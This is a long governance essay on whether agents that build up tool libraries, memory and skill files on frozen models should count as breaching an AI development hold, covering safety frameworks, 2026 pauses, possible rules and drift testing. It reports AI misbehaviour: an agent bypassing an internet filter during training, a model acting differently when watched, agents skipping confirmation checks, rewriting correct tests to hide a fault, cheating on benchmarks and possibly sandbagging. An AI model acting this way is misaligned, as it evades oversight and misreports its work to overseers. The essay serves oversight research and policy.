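One of the risks OpenAI tracks is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including "to increase the system's own capability". Agents that improve their own code library seem to fit this description. But OpenAI's highest threshold for this risk is either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Accumulated tools, memory and knowledge could help agents reach the first, but the second would not happen while weights are frozen. If a system crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI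 doesn't define "development", so it could arguably stop training and let the agents keep writing files.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has changed in much the same way as Anthropic's policy. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, retesting depends on whether an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. A frozen model with a new store might well perform better, but it may not count as an updated model. Under the 2024 version, the company would at least have aimed to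 retest it as time passed.

### What the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights. According to eWeek, the company paused its largest planned run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Neither measure stopped agents on existing models from working and saving what they learned. At the rates assumed earlier, 1,000 agents would add about 420 useful files to their store in two weeks.

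The security measures that came with the pause may have limited accumulation more than the pause itself did. eWeek reports that OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (confining a program to a sealed-off part of a computer). An agent that can't reach a shared folder can't read other agents' notes or leave any for them. But OpenAI's aim was to stop agents from breaking out, and it could have restored access to approved data stores at any time.

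The September pause went much further. An agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A model without tools can't open a folder, run a script or save a skill file. The pause therefore stopped nearly all accumulation by the models it covered, although OpenAI had imposed it for a different reason.

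The pause still left some ways for a store to grow. Employees could save a model's plain text answers and pass them on by hand. Less capable models could keep using tools and adding to files that the stronger models might read later. In the banking experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did better with a store that a weaker model had built. The announcement was also unclear about whether the pause covered customers' agents, and newspapers mostly described the pause as one in training.

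Stopping accumulation this way also stopped the strongest models from doing any safety research that required tools. OpenAI could accept that for a short time, but the same restriction would not work for a hold meant to give agents years to do alignment research.

Anthropic took a narrower step in November. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. Its existing models kept running, and Claude was helping to write in-house replacements for software from outside suppliers, so the company's code was growing during the delay. In six weeks, the 1,000 agents in the example would add about 1,260 useful files.

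Anthropic did not intend the delay as a hold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development, and calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law that would include risk assessments, independent testing and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable ones. As Mathur describes the plan, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or starting to use one internally. Giving an existing model new files would not trigger that duty, though the speed limits might apply, depending on how lawmakers defined self-improvement.

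### Which texts catch a growing store

The table assumes that the weights stay the same and only the store grows.

| Text or pause | Trigger or scope | Does it catch accumulation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties begin when a model is released and include assessing risks from its use | Silent; no set time for a retest |
| Commission guidelines | Modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute | No |
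| EU Code of Practice | Material change in capability, tools or use; updates at least every six months for the most capable models | Probably, if the model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Ambiguous |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, from 2027 | Ambiguous |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Six months of fine-tuning and elicitation, by the calendar | Yes, though the test might leave out the store |
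| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis of a riskier model | Partly; no express duty to retest an old model |
| OpenAI, version 2 | More capable agentic systems; significant changes in deployment conditions | Yes, if the gain is large and someone notices it |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Updated model with meaningful new capabilities or better performance | Ambiguous |
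| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Mostly, for those models |
| Anthropic's November delay | Initial training of the next model | No |

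## Whether accumulation should count as breaching a hold

The rules now in force mostly leave it unclear whether a growing store matters, so anyone who writes a hold will have to decide. The case for counting accumulation as a breach is short:

1. A hold exists to keep dangerous capability below a chosen level.
2. Danger depends on what the whole system can do, and the model is only one part of it.
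3. Accumulation raises what the whole system can do.
4. Enough accumulation therefore breaks the hold, even if nobody touches the weights.

How much gain counts as a breach depends on where the hold sets the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 50% on the inspector's exam. In the earlier invented example, the July store brought the system to 48% with the old harness, just under the ceiling, and to 60% with the new one, which would be a breach. But if the parties had agreed to freeze AI where it stood on 1 January, the ceiling would be the January score of 40%, and any measurable gain would break the hold. Agents could hardly do alignment research under that hold, because they couldn't keep useful notes. A workable hold has to leave some room between the system's starting score and the ceiling.

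A breach also differs from a reason to retest. A breach means that a party did something it had promised not to do and must undo it or face a penalty. A reason to retest means that an old test result may no longer apply, so somebody has to measure the system again before relying on it, but nothing else is prohibited. A growing store will usually give a reason to retest long before anyone can show a breach, because the number of files is a poor measure of what agents can do with them.

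### New models or dangerous capabilities

Some supporters of a hold only want to stop companies from creating new models that nobody understands yet. A model that people have used for a year has a track record, and giving it a library doesn't produce a new model with unknown goals. The draft treaty behind Plan S comes close to this view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could keep running on monitored chips.

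But this permission depends on how capable the existing models are. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current AIs didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference alone. They think that if a system could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Enough accumulation could therefore remove the reason for letting an old model run freely.

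Existing models are also less well understood than the narrower aim assumes. According to Rodriguez, testers of OpenAI's Astra found that it could recognize a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that people were reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. A hold that began that month would have frozen a poorly understood model, and its agents would then have started filling a store.

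The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* could support either a hold on new models or a limit on capability. It warns that capability may outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, a concern that applies to new models as much as to any particular level of capability. In a comment published with the letter, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever asks for tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities", which fits a limit on capability better.

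*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another system that could, or be modified to do either. If six months of files could turn the January model into a dangerous system, then by this definition the model was already dangerous on 1 January, and the breach happened when the company trained it. This avoids arguments about individual files, but somebody would have to judge before training the most that any possible store could add, and nobody knows how to do that. Barnett concludes that governments should act early and leave a wide margin.

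Another proposal, modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, measures the margin in time. It would limit AI to a level from which a skilled, well-funded rogue team would need two to three years to build a gravely dangerous system. Because the estimates are so rough, the proposer asks for two to three years to be confident of at least one. Accumulation could use up this margin without making any system dangerous. If the rogue team had a copy of a library of research tools that made AI research 1.5 times as fast, three years would shrink to two.

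### The model or the whole system

One might argue that a hold has to regulate the model because nothing else stays fixed long enough to inspect. A model is a very large file that an inspector can compare with a copy, while a system changes whenever an engineer edits the harness or an agent saves a note. Plan A also allows AI as a whole to become far more productive during its pause. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the pause comes when AIs outperform top human experts, but the number of AIs keeps growing, with countries trading permits that cap growth at one doubling a year. If a billion extra agents don't breach the hold, it seems strange that accumulated documents could.

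The folder can still matter more than extra copies. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the autumn of 2025 and used it for hacking. The danger came from combining the model with the scaffold, which the group did after Anthropic had released the model. Under Plan A, extra copies might be harder to watch, but they have abilities that the overseers have already tested, whereas a new folder can change what every copy can do.

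A better objection is that danger depends on more than capability. If the same 10,000 files included monitoring software that catches misbehaving agents, the store could make the system more capable and the world safer. This is a good reason to limit risk instead of capability, if anyone can measure risk well enough.

### Local knowledge

Most gains from accumulation may be too local to matter. An agent that learns how one laboratory's queue works, for example, is no more dangerous to the rest of the world. Goemans and colleagues think that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier. The puzzle experiments also suggest that gains are local, since stored programs barely helped with unfamiliar rules.

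That reply works for the queue, but a hold should guard against some kinds of local knowledge. Notes on the laboratory's network permissions and on the hours when nobody reads the logs are entirely local, and they would be very useful to an agent trying to escape. Automating AI research inside a single company is also largely a local skill, because the agents need to know that company's code, data and past experiments but don't need to be good at law or medicine.

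Agents can also discover things that nobody knew. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed circuits for quantum computers. The model proposed a design, got a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Anthropic, which makes the model, says that some of the circuits were at least ten times more efficient than published ones. The task was a favorable one because a program could check every attempt. An agent could save such a circuit in a library, and every later agent could start from it. The gain would be narrow, but in a field such as software security a narrow gain might be enough to cross a threshold.

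### Reading, deleting and the benefits of a store

Since people can read a store and remove a dangerous item, it might be sensible to let stores grow and clean them up when necessary. Governments can't count on being able to remove a dangerous model. Barnett argues that once other countries know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte.

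A store is much smaller than a model's weights. If 10,000 files average 10 kilobytes each, they take up 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth as much, and would fit on a memory stick. A company can easily delete the copy on its own server, but proving to a rival that no other copy exists would be at least as hard as it is for weights. At five minutes per file, one person would need about 21 working weeks to read the store, and the agents would have written many more files by then. Being able to delete a store is a good reason for a mild penalty when a company reports a problem promptly, but a weak reason for leaving stores out of the hold.

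The strongest objection to counting accumulation as a breach is that the hold is meant to produce better tools for alignment research, so a rule that treats every useful file as a violation would defeat its purpose. But few tools help only with alignment. A library that runs experiments reliably will run capabilities experiments too, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that a regulator could separate alignment research from capabilities research, since most research is probably a mixture. The parties could instead choose a starting capability level low enough that the system would stay under the ceiling after several years of useful accumulation. Research would be somewhat slower at first, since the agents would be less capable than they might have been.

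### Whether anyone could enforce it

Even if all these objections fail, a rule against accumulation would be a rule against text files, and one supporter of moratoriums on new data centres has argued that no government could enforce it. This writer divides an AI system's capability into six layers. A moratorium limits pre-training, later training and, to some extent, run-time compute, but it barely touches the other three: harnesses, the prompts and skill files that fill the context, and the outside software and data that people are rebuilding for agents. A harness can be a few hundred lines of code, and a skill file is an ordinary document, so neither can be spotted by satellite or kept out by an embargo. Yet the writer cites early evidence that skill files written by people raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points.

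The writer also expects limits. Testing new harnesses and files uses inference, so scarce computing power would slow the work, and large teams of agents may not work well until models improve. The gains may also flatten, since the easiest ones tend to come first. The writer guesses that all these techniques together might make a fixed model two or three times as capable, but not ten times.

This factor of two to three is one person's guess, and it has no unit. If it refers to training compute, it equals about 8 to 13 months of algorithmic progress at the rate Carlsmith cites. If it refers to task length, an agent that now completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two- or three-day tasks just as often. Either gain would matter a great deal to a hold with a safety margin of about a year.

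A hold could limit what the whole system achieves in a test, whatever files it contains, just as drink-driving laws limit the alcohol in a driver's blood without regulating what people pour at home. It therefore doesn't need a ban on writing files, which the enforcement argument rules out.

This works only where inspectors can reach the system. During a hold, the strongest closed models would run on the servers of a few companies, which inspectors could visit. Inspectors could not reach every copy of an openly released model. Barnett notes that a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train a frontier model, while a cluster with only a few can run it. Goemans and colleagues point out that the recipe for a good scaffold spreads freely once people know it. A government worried about stores built around an open model could do little after the release, so it would have to consider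 them beforehand.

Governments have tried to restrict text before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Scher and colleagues cite the law as a precedent for limits on AI research, though American courts have never settled whether the law is constitutional. The treaty they propose would also require each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. If an agent repairing a slow script happened to find a far cheaper way to train models, that would be an accidental discovery.

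### Five rules a hold could use

The simplest rule forbids changing the weights of a frontier model. An inspector with a trusted copy from the first day of the hold can check compliance without judging what the model can do. But the rule would not cover anything that agents save as text or code, or any improvement in the harness.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains versions of four other rules. Lifland and colleagues call these versions tentative and say they are designed mainly to slow AI development.

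One of them is a limit on training compute. As a stopgap, companies would spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training or for their own agents. Later they might have to spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which is about a fifth of the safety share.

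Such a limit might speed up accumulation, because companies would move their training chips to other work. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Customers' agents would then have nearly three times as much compute, which they could use to write files for each other. Lifland and colleagues would forbid companies to train on customers' data, but copying a customer's skill file into the company's own store isn't training. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute, so any tools that agents wrote with that compute would help every competitor.

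One sceptic of compute limits fears that developers would respond by building systems out of more separate parts, and that most people might then believe development had paused while capabilities grew at 95% of their former pace. Anthropic's recent delay shows a mild form of this problem. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

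Scher and colleagues would limit compute and also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, because better algorithms could substitute for more chips. Their draft article covers better training methods, and their notes extend the ban to algorithms used in inference. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would be exempt. The ban might well cover a general method for helping agents find the right file, but it would not cover notes on one laboratory's queue.

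A minimum-age rule would allow only older models to help with AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest waiting at least nine months after a model finishes training. The wait would give outsiders time to find the model's faults before it helped build a successor, and would delay the use of AIs able to sabotage that work. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. According to Business Standard, it won't use a new frontier model to improve future models until 14 days after training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

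This rule would miss almost all accumulation, and nine months into a hold it would restrict nothing, because every existing model would be old enough. An old model could also benefit from files that a newer one wrote, much as Mistral Large benefited from a stronger model's store. A company could have its newest model write coding guides during ordinary customer work, then give the guides to the old model that does AI research. Lawyers could dispute whether the new model had "assisted" the research.

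The argument for counting accumulation as a breach best fits a hold that sets a ceiling on measured capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest using a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and including some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might train its AI to do badly on the tests. One way for auditors to detect this is to fine-tune the model on the relevant tasks, so a hold that froze all weights would have to let inspectors train a copy.

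What a ceiling would miss depends on what the inspectors test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had four equally likely options. The July model would have the same perplexity as the January model on ordinary text, so only the "other measurements" could reveal the effect of its store. An average over many benchmarks could also hide a large change in one dangerous field.

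Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk would be best, if governments could make it work. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average below a limit such as 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months, which is far from safe. Because the estimates look ahead, assessors would have to consider what agents are likely to add to their store as well as what it already contains. They could also give credit for files that make the system safer.

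A risk limit would miss whatever the assessors can't estimate, such as whether a new library has raised the monthly risk from 0.9% to 1.1%. Companies would pressure the assessors, as Lifland and colleagues admit, and a hostile government could use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control it.

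### The same six cases under each rule

Suppose that the laboratory's hold began on 1 January and that the following happened over the next six months:

- An agent saved a one-page note on fixing a bug in the job queue.
- Agents built a library of 10,000 files on running machine learning experiments.
- Agents assembled a reusable toolkit that finds and exploits flaws in common software, for testing the laboratory's own security.
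- Engineers trained a small retriever to search the library.
- Engineers trained a new adapter on the day's sessions every night.
- The laboratory gave the whole library to a newer model, which had finished training in December and had not yet done any work.

The table assumes that the compute limit leaves a small allowance for training, that the age limit is nine months, and that the ceiling applies to the whole system, including its store.

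| Case | Frozen weights | Limited training compute | Minimum model age | Measured ceiling | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-fix note | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 10,000-file research library | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, if old models wrote it | Retest | Retest |
| Cyber toolkit | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Retest, if the ceiling covers hacking | Breach if agents use it before a retest |
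| Trained retriever | Permitted, if the rule covers only the main model | Permitted | Breach if it assists AI research | Retest | Retest |
| Nightly adapters | Breach | Permitted within the allowance | Breach if they assist AI research | Retest every version | Retest |
| Library given to a newer model | Permitted | Permitted | Breach if it does AI research before September | Retest | Breach if used before a retest |

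An inspector can apply the rules on weights, compute and age immediately by looking up the relevant facts. Because these rules depend only on such facts, they give the same verdict for the library and the cyber toolkit as for the note about the queue. A ceiling or a risk limit can distinguish these cases, but only after somebody has tested the system, so most of the "retest" entries could change to either of the other verdicts.

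Training a small retriever like the router in Memento-Skills takes negligible compute, but using it to assist AI research would break the literal wording of the age rule, which bars any AI trained within the past nine months from such work. A regulator would probably exempt search tools. That might be a mistake, because a system that relies on accumulated files depends heavily on finding the right one. The forum post *Einstein with Alzheimer's* cites MemRL, a 2026 project in which a frozen model that learned which memories to use beat stronger models without memory. The post doesn't describe the experiment in any detail, so this is only a hint that a learned retriever could matter more than its size suggests.

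The rules differ most in how they treat nightly adapters. If each run used 10^20 operations, each would be far below the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, but added together they would reach that threshold after 100 nights. Under the age rule, a model that trained last night is one day old, however long ago its original training ended. A ceiling would require testing each version, or more than 180 tests in six months. Risk assessors might manage better, because they could approve the training process for the coming month instead of judging each version.

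The library's move to a newer model exposes the largest gap. Nobody changed any weights or trained anything after 1 January, so the first two rules permit the move. But nobody has tested the new model with the library, and earlier separate tests might not predict what they can do together. The parties could close part of this gap by listing the models that may run during the hold.

The argument for counting accumulation doesn't show that every one of these cases is a breach. The note should be permitted. The library should trigger a retest, but the agents could keep using it in the meantime, because it grows gradually and much of it helps alignment research. The retriever should also trigger a retest, as a large change to the harness would.

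The toolkit is more urgent, and the laboratory should keep agents from using it until the retest is over. A permanent ban would go too far, because the hold depends on good security and the toolkit is meant to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities in its recent security work, according to UA.News. The laboratory should also withhold the library from the newer model until the two have been tested together.

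Nightly adapters are the strongest candidate for an automatic breach. They may add less capability than the library does, but nobody can read what they have learned, and inspectors could not keep up with a new version every day. A laboratory that wanted to use them could ask to release one every few months, with a full test each time.

When a retest shows the system is over the ceiling, the response can be milder than it would be for a new model. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, companies would pause certain work whenever one of them discovered sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume after analyzing the problem and taking adequate precautions. The laboratory could do the same on a smaller scale. If its system scored 52% in July against a ceiling of 50%, the laboratory could go back to the June store, keep its agents working, and find out which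 of July's files raised the score.

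## Detecting and limiting drift during a hold

Most of the mixed cases above ended in a retest. A hold therefore needs a test that can detect growth in the system's stored tools, memory and knowledge, and a way to slow that growth if there is too much. Both are difficult because most AI testing is done on the assumption that the system won't change afterward.

### Why a test at release goes out of date

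In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting software flaws. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns from them how to exploit those vulnerabilities better. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, so it refuses less often. The evaluators' report is no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

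Changing a memory store makes earlier test results out of date, just as changing the weights does. Barez, writing about models whose weights change, expressly sets memory and retrieval aside because people can delete a harmful document. That makes a store easier to repair, but somebody still has to notice the bad file first. Freezing the weights does avoid one problem described in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, which is that a model can pass every standard test of its visible behavior and then become badly misaligned after a single harmless-looking weight update.

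In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a system changes as it gains experience, because a test at release captures only the starting point. Their argument covers systems that only write to a store. Monitoring after release doesn't solve the problem because developers tune their monitors on the system they released, so a monitor tuned in January might miss a way of working that agents learned in April.

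Outsiders often can't tell which system a published test describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documents of 13 providers, seven model developers and six hosting companies. None fully linked the system it had tested to the one its customers were using. The paper also tested deployed systems, in one case over 30 days, and found that behavior could vary with time, language and host. It couldn't trace the variation to a cause because there was no documented link to a tested version.

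Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found the same gap at nine developers, although seven of them published numerical safety results. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. But the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents that changes if anything in the deployment changes. A laboratory could hash its whole store every night, so that an inspector could later check which files a test had covered.

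### Testing where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system changes by putting copies of it in a sandbox and letting them learn over many sessions. Evaluators could script the work, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals they would switch off learning, test the system's abilities and habits, and switch learning back on. They would then train a monitor on the results to forecast how a deployed copy will change, with a stated margin of error.

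For a hold, evaluators could use this method on 1 January to estimate what the agents might be able to do in July. But a sandbox that reproduced six months of work by 1,000 agents would use as much computing as the original work, and would produce the store that the inspectors were worried about. Evaluators would have to run a smaller version and extrapolate, then delete the files.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two deeper obstacles, both drawn from the mathematics of changing systems. The first is sensitivity to small differences. Suppose two identical copies of the laboratory start work on the same day. In one, a test of a detection method crashes by chance on the third day, and an agent records that the method doesn't work. Later agents read the note and try other methods. After six months the two stores may have little in common. Tiny errors in measuring today's weather similarly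 grow until the forecast is useless.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several possible end states. If a harness favors notes that earlier agents found useful, agents will use those notes more, and the store may settle around one way of working. Watching runs that settle into good habits doesn't show which bad habits other runs might settle into. If evaluators watch 20 sandbox runs and all are harmless, the chance that the next run goes wrong could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if it starts under the same conditions. An attacker who feeds the agents chosen inputs could make a rare bad outcome much more likely.

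Nobody has shown that small differences between agents' stores grow into large ones, as they do in weather. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this plausible and note that one pair of diverging runs would demonstrate it, while no number of similar runs could rule it out. They want evaluators to start testing today's systems in sandboxes to find out. They also suggest that developers favor systems that are easier to forecast, such as ones that stop accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable, or that pause and roll back learning when a monitor can no longer track them. Both would be simple to build for a store of text files, since a laboratory can block writing to a folder or restore last week's copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that developers would be free to ignore this advice.

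### A measurement that inspectors could run now

Even if long forecasts fail, inspectors can measure often. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing a system that has its accumulated memory with the same system after a reset, as Lenton and colleagues did with their wiped-memory control. During a hold, the procedure could go like this:

1. Before the hold begins, the inspectors write a large set of secret tasks and fix the compute budget for each one.
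2. On a date that the laboratory doesn't know in advance, they copy the live system, including the weights, the harness, the search index and every store that agents can read. They record a hash of the copy.
3. They disconnect the copy from the network and from the live stores.
4. They run every task with the stores in place, restoring the copy after each task so that nothing carries over to the next.
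5. They return the stores to their contents on the first day of the hold and run the same tasks again, with the same harness and budget.
6. They record both scores and the gap between them, then delete everything that the agents wrote during the test.
7. They repeat the procedure every month, replacing some of the tasks each time.

Deleting the agents' files also addresses one of Barez's worries, that a system tested continuously may learn to pass the tests. The inspectors should still search the live store for notes about what a test looks like, since an agent that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than usual.

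The gap between the scores with the stores in place and with them reset reflects the stores' effect on capability, while a rise in the reset score suggests some other change, probably in the harness. A ceiling on measured capability would apply to the score with the stores in place.

Agents may have good files that they never open, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the store is useless. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests checking separately whether the system kept a lesson, found it, used it and benefited from it. The inspectors could estimate the gain from unopened files by putting the right files directly into the context for a sample of tasks.

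*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a test of memory needs at least three versions, because a gain could come from text copied from an earlier attempt rather than from the lesson the agent drew from it. It also recommends making the main comparison on tasks for which the memory had something relevant. If the memory covers a quarter of the tasks and adds 20 points on those, the average over all tasks rises by only 5 points. Inspectors should report both figures.

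The procedure depends on the copy being complete. A laboratory that wanted to cheat could keep its best files on another server. Inspectors could look for this by checking the harness logs for files that live agents had opened but that were missing from the copy.

### How many tasks it takes to see a five-point rise

The same system will pass some tasks on one run and fail them on the next. Suppose that, over an unlimited number of tasks, the system would pass 40% with its original store and 45% with its July store, and that 20% of tasks would give different results in the two runs. Then 12.5% of tasks must change from fail to pass and 7.5% from pass to fail, for a net gain of 5 points.

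With n tasks, the standard error of the measured gap is

√((0.20 − 0.05²) / n)

For 100 tasks this is about 4.4 percentage points. The measured gap would usually fall somewhere between −4 and +14 points, so an inspector could easily see no rise, or one nearly three times too large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 2.5% risk of reporting a rise when there is none, the inspector needs

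n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 620 tasks

The table gives the same calculation for other gains. In the last column, the inspector uses different tasks for the two runs, which adds noise because some tasks are harder than others.

| True rise, from 40% | Tasks needed, same tasks in both runs | Tasks needed in each run, different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 | 9,500 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,530 |
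| 10 points | 150 | 385 |

Published experiments are often much smaller than this. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared a plain agent with the same agent inside a memory system that was still empty. It ran 86 to 88 tasks per model, four times each. One model scored 5.2 points higher with the empty memory system, but the uncertainty range was −1.2 to +11.6, so the difference could easily be chance.

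Repeating the same tasks narrows the uncertainty in a success rate less than adding new tasks does. Mistral Large's 28.9% success rate with Claude Sonnet's store came from 388 attempts, four at each of 97 tasks. Tablan and colleagues reported an uncertainty range of 22% to 36%, whereas 388 independent attempts would have given a range of about 24% to 33%. The repeated attempts therefore gave about as much information as 170 independent ones.

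Computing power wouldn't be a serious obstacle. If each task fits in one session, running 620 tasks twice takes 1,240 sessions, and the laboratory's agents complete 3,000 a day. Writing the tasks would be harder. If an expert needs ten hours to write and check each one, 620 tasks would take about three years of one person's work, and the inspectors would need new tasks as old ones leaked.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 2.5% chance of showing a rise when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in six months is about 14%. Inspectors should therefore confirm a rise on fresh tasks before anyone has to act on it.

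### Changes in behavior and values

So far the exam has measured agents' capabilities, but a store can also change their tendencies, including how often they refuse harmful requests or check with a person before taking a risky step. Some of the evidence for this is strong.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent with frozen weights work through ordinary software repair problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had worked, none of which concerned harmful requests. With these strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

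Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found something similar with newer models. In one experiment, an agent asked for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The user told it not to keep asking, and the agent saved a note about this. The researchers then gave the note to a fresh session of the same model, with a simulated task where a mistake would be serious, such as changing a payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of these sessions, depending on the kind of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without a note, both did so in less than 1%.

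Another experiment is closer to what agents would do in a laboratory. Agents repaired out-of-date software tests that needed changing and took notes on the procedure. They were then given correct tests that had caught a real fault, and often rewrote those too. One fault gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Across five models, agents with notes hid it in 33 of 60 sessions, compared with none of 15 without notes. In the example at the start, an agent has to check whether a detection method finds a deliberately hidden fault. If the store contains a note to change any check that fails, the agent might report that the method works when it doesn't.

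Stronger models weren't consistently safer. On a benchmark whose tests can be passed only by cheating, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5, the strongest model. Liang and colleagues mostly tested models from one company, on short tasks designed to provoke failures, and always loaded the notes automatically. The rates would probably be lower in an ordinary laboratory, particularly if the harness retrieved such notes only for related work.

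Behavioral changes this large are much easier to detect than a five-point gain in capability. If a note raises unsafe actions from 1% to 35%, a few dozen well-chosen test tasks will reveal it. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring such drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between two versions of a system. If inspectors send 1,000 test requests to the January and July systems, and 80 that used to produce a question to a person now produce an action, those 80 add 8 percentage points to the measure, and inspectors can examine them for the cause. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer. Inspectors would also have to run the January system twice to find out how often its outcomes vary between runs.

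The idea that agents could develop new goals and pass them to each other is much more speculative. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways this might happen. Agents may learn bad behavior from jobs that reward it, as people paid by the hour may become less honest about their time. An agent that thinks about a conflict between goals such as being helpful and avoiding harm may rank one above the other and save that conclusion. Agents that share a memory may pick up goals from one another. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence would spread most readily, because an agent with such goals has a reason to pass them on.

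This argument is mostly by analogy. In the closest real case in the post, chatbots persuaded users to share prompts that recreated a particular persona, so people did the spreading. The experiments do support one step. When users asked for speed on a single task, a judge model classified 77% to 99% of each model's resulting notes as standing goals, and only 32 of 575 notes limited the goal to that task. Any agent that loaded such a note from a shared store would presumably act on it too. But the note is a misremembered instruction, and no experiment described here shows an agent forming its own long-term goal and spreading it through a store.

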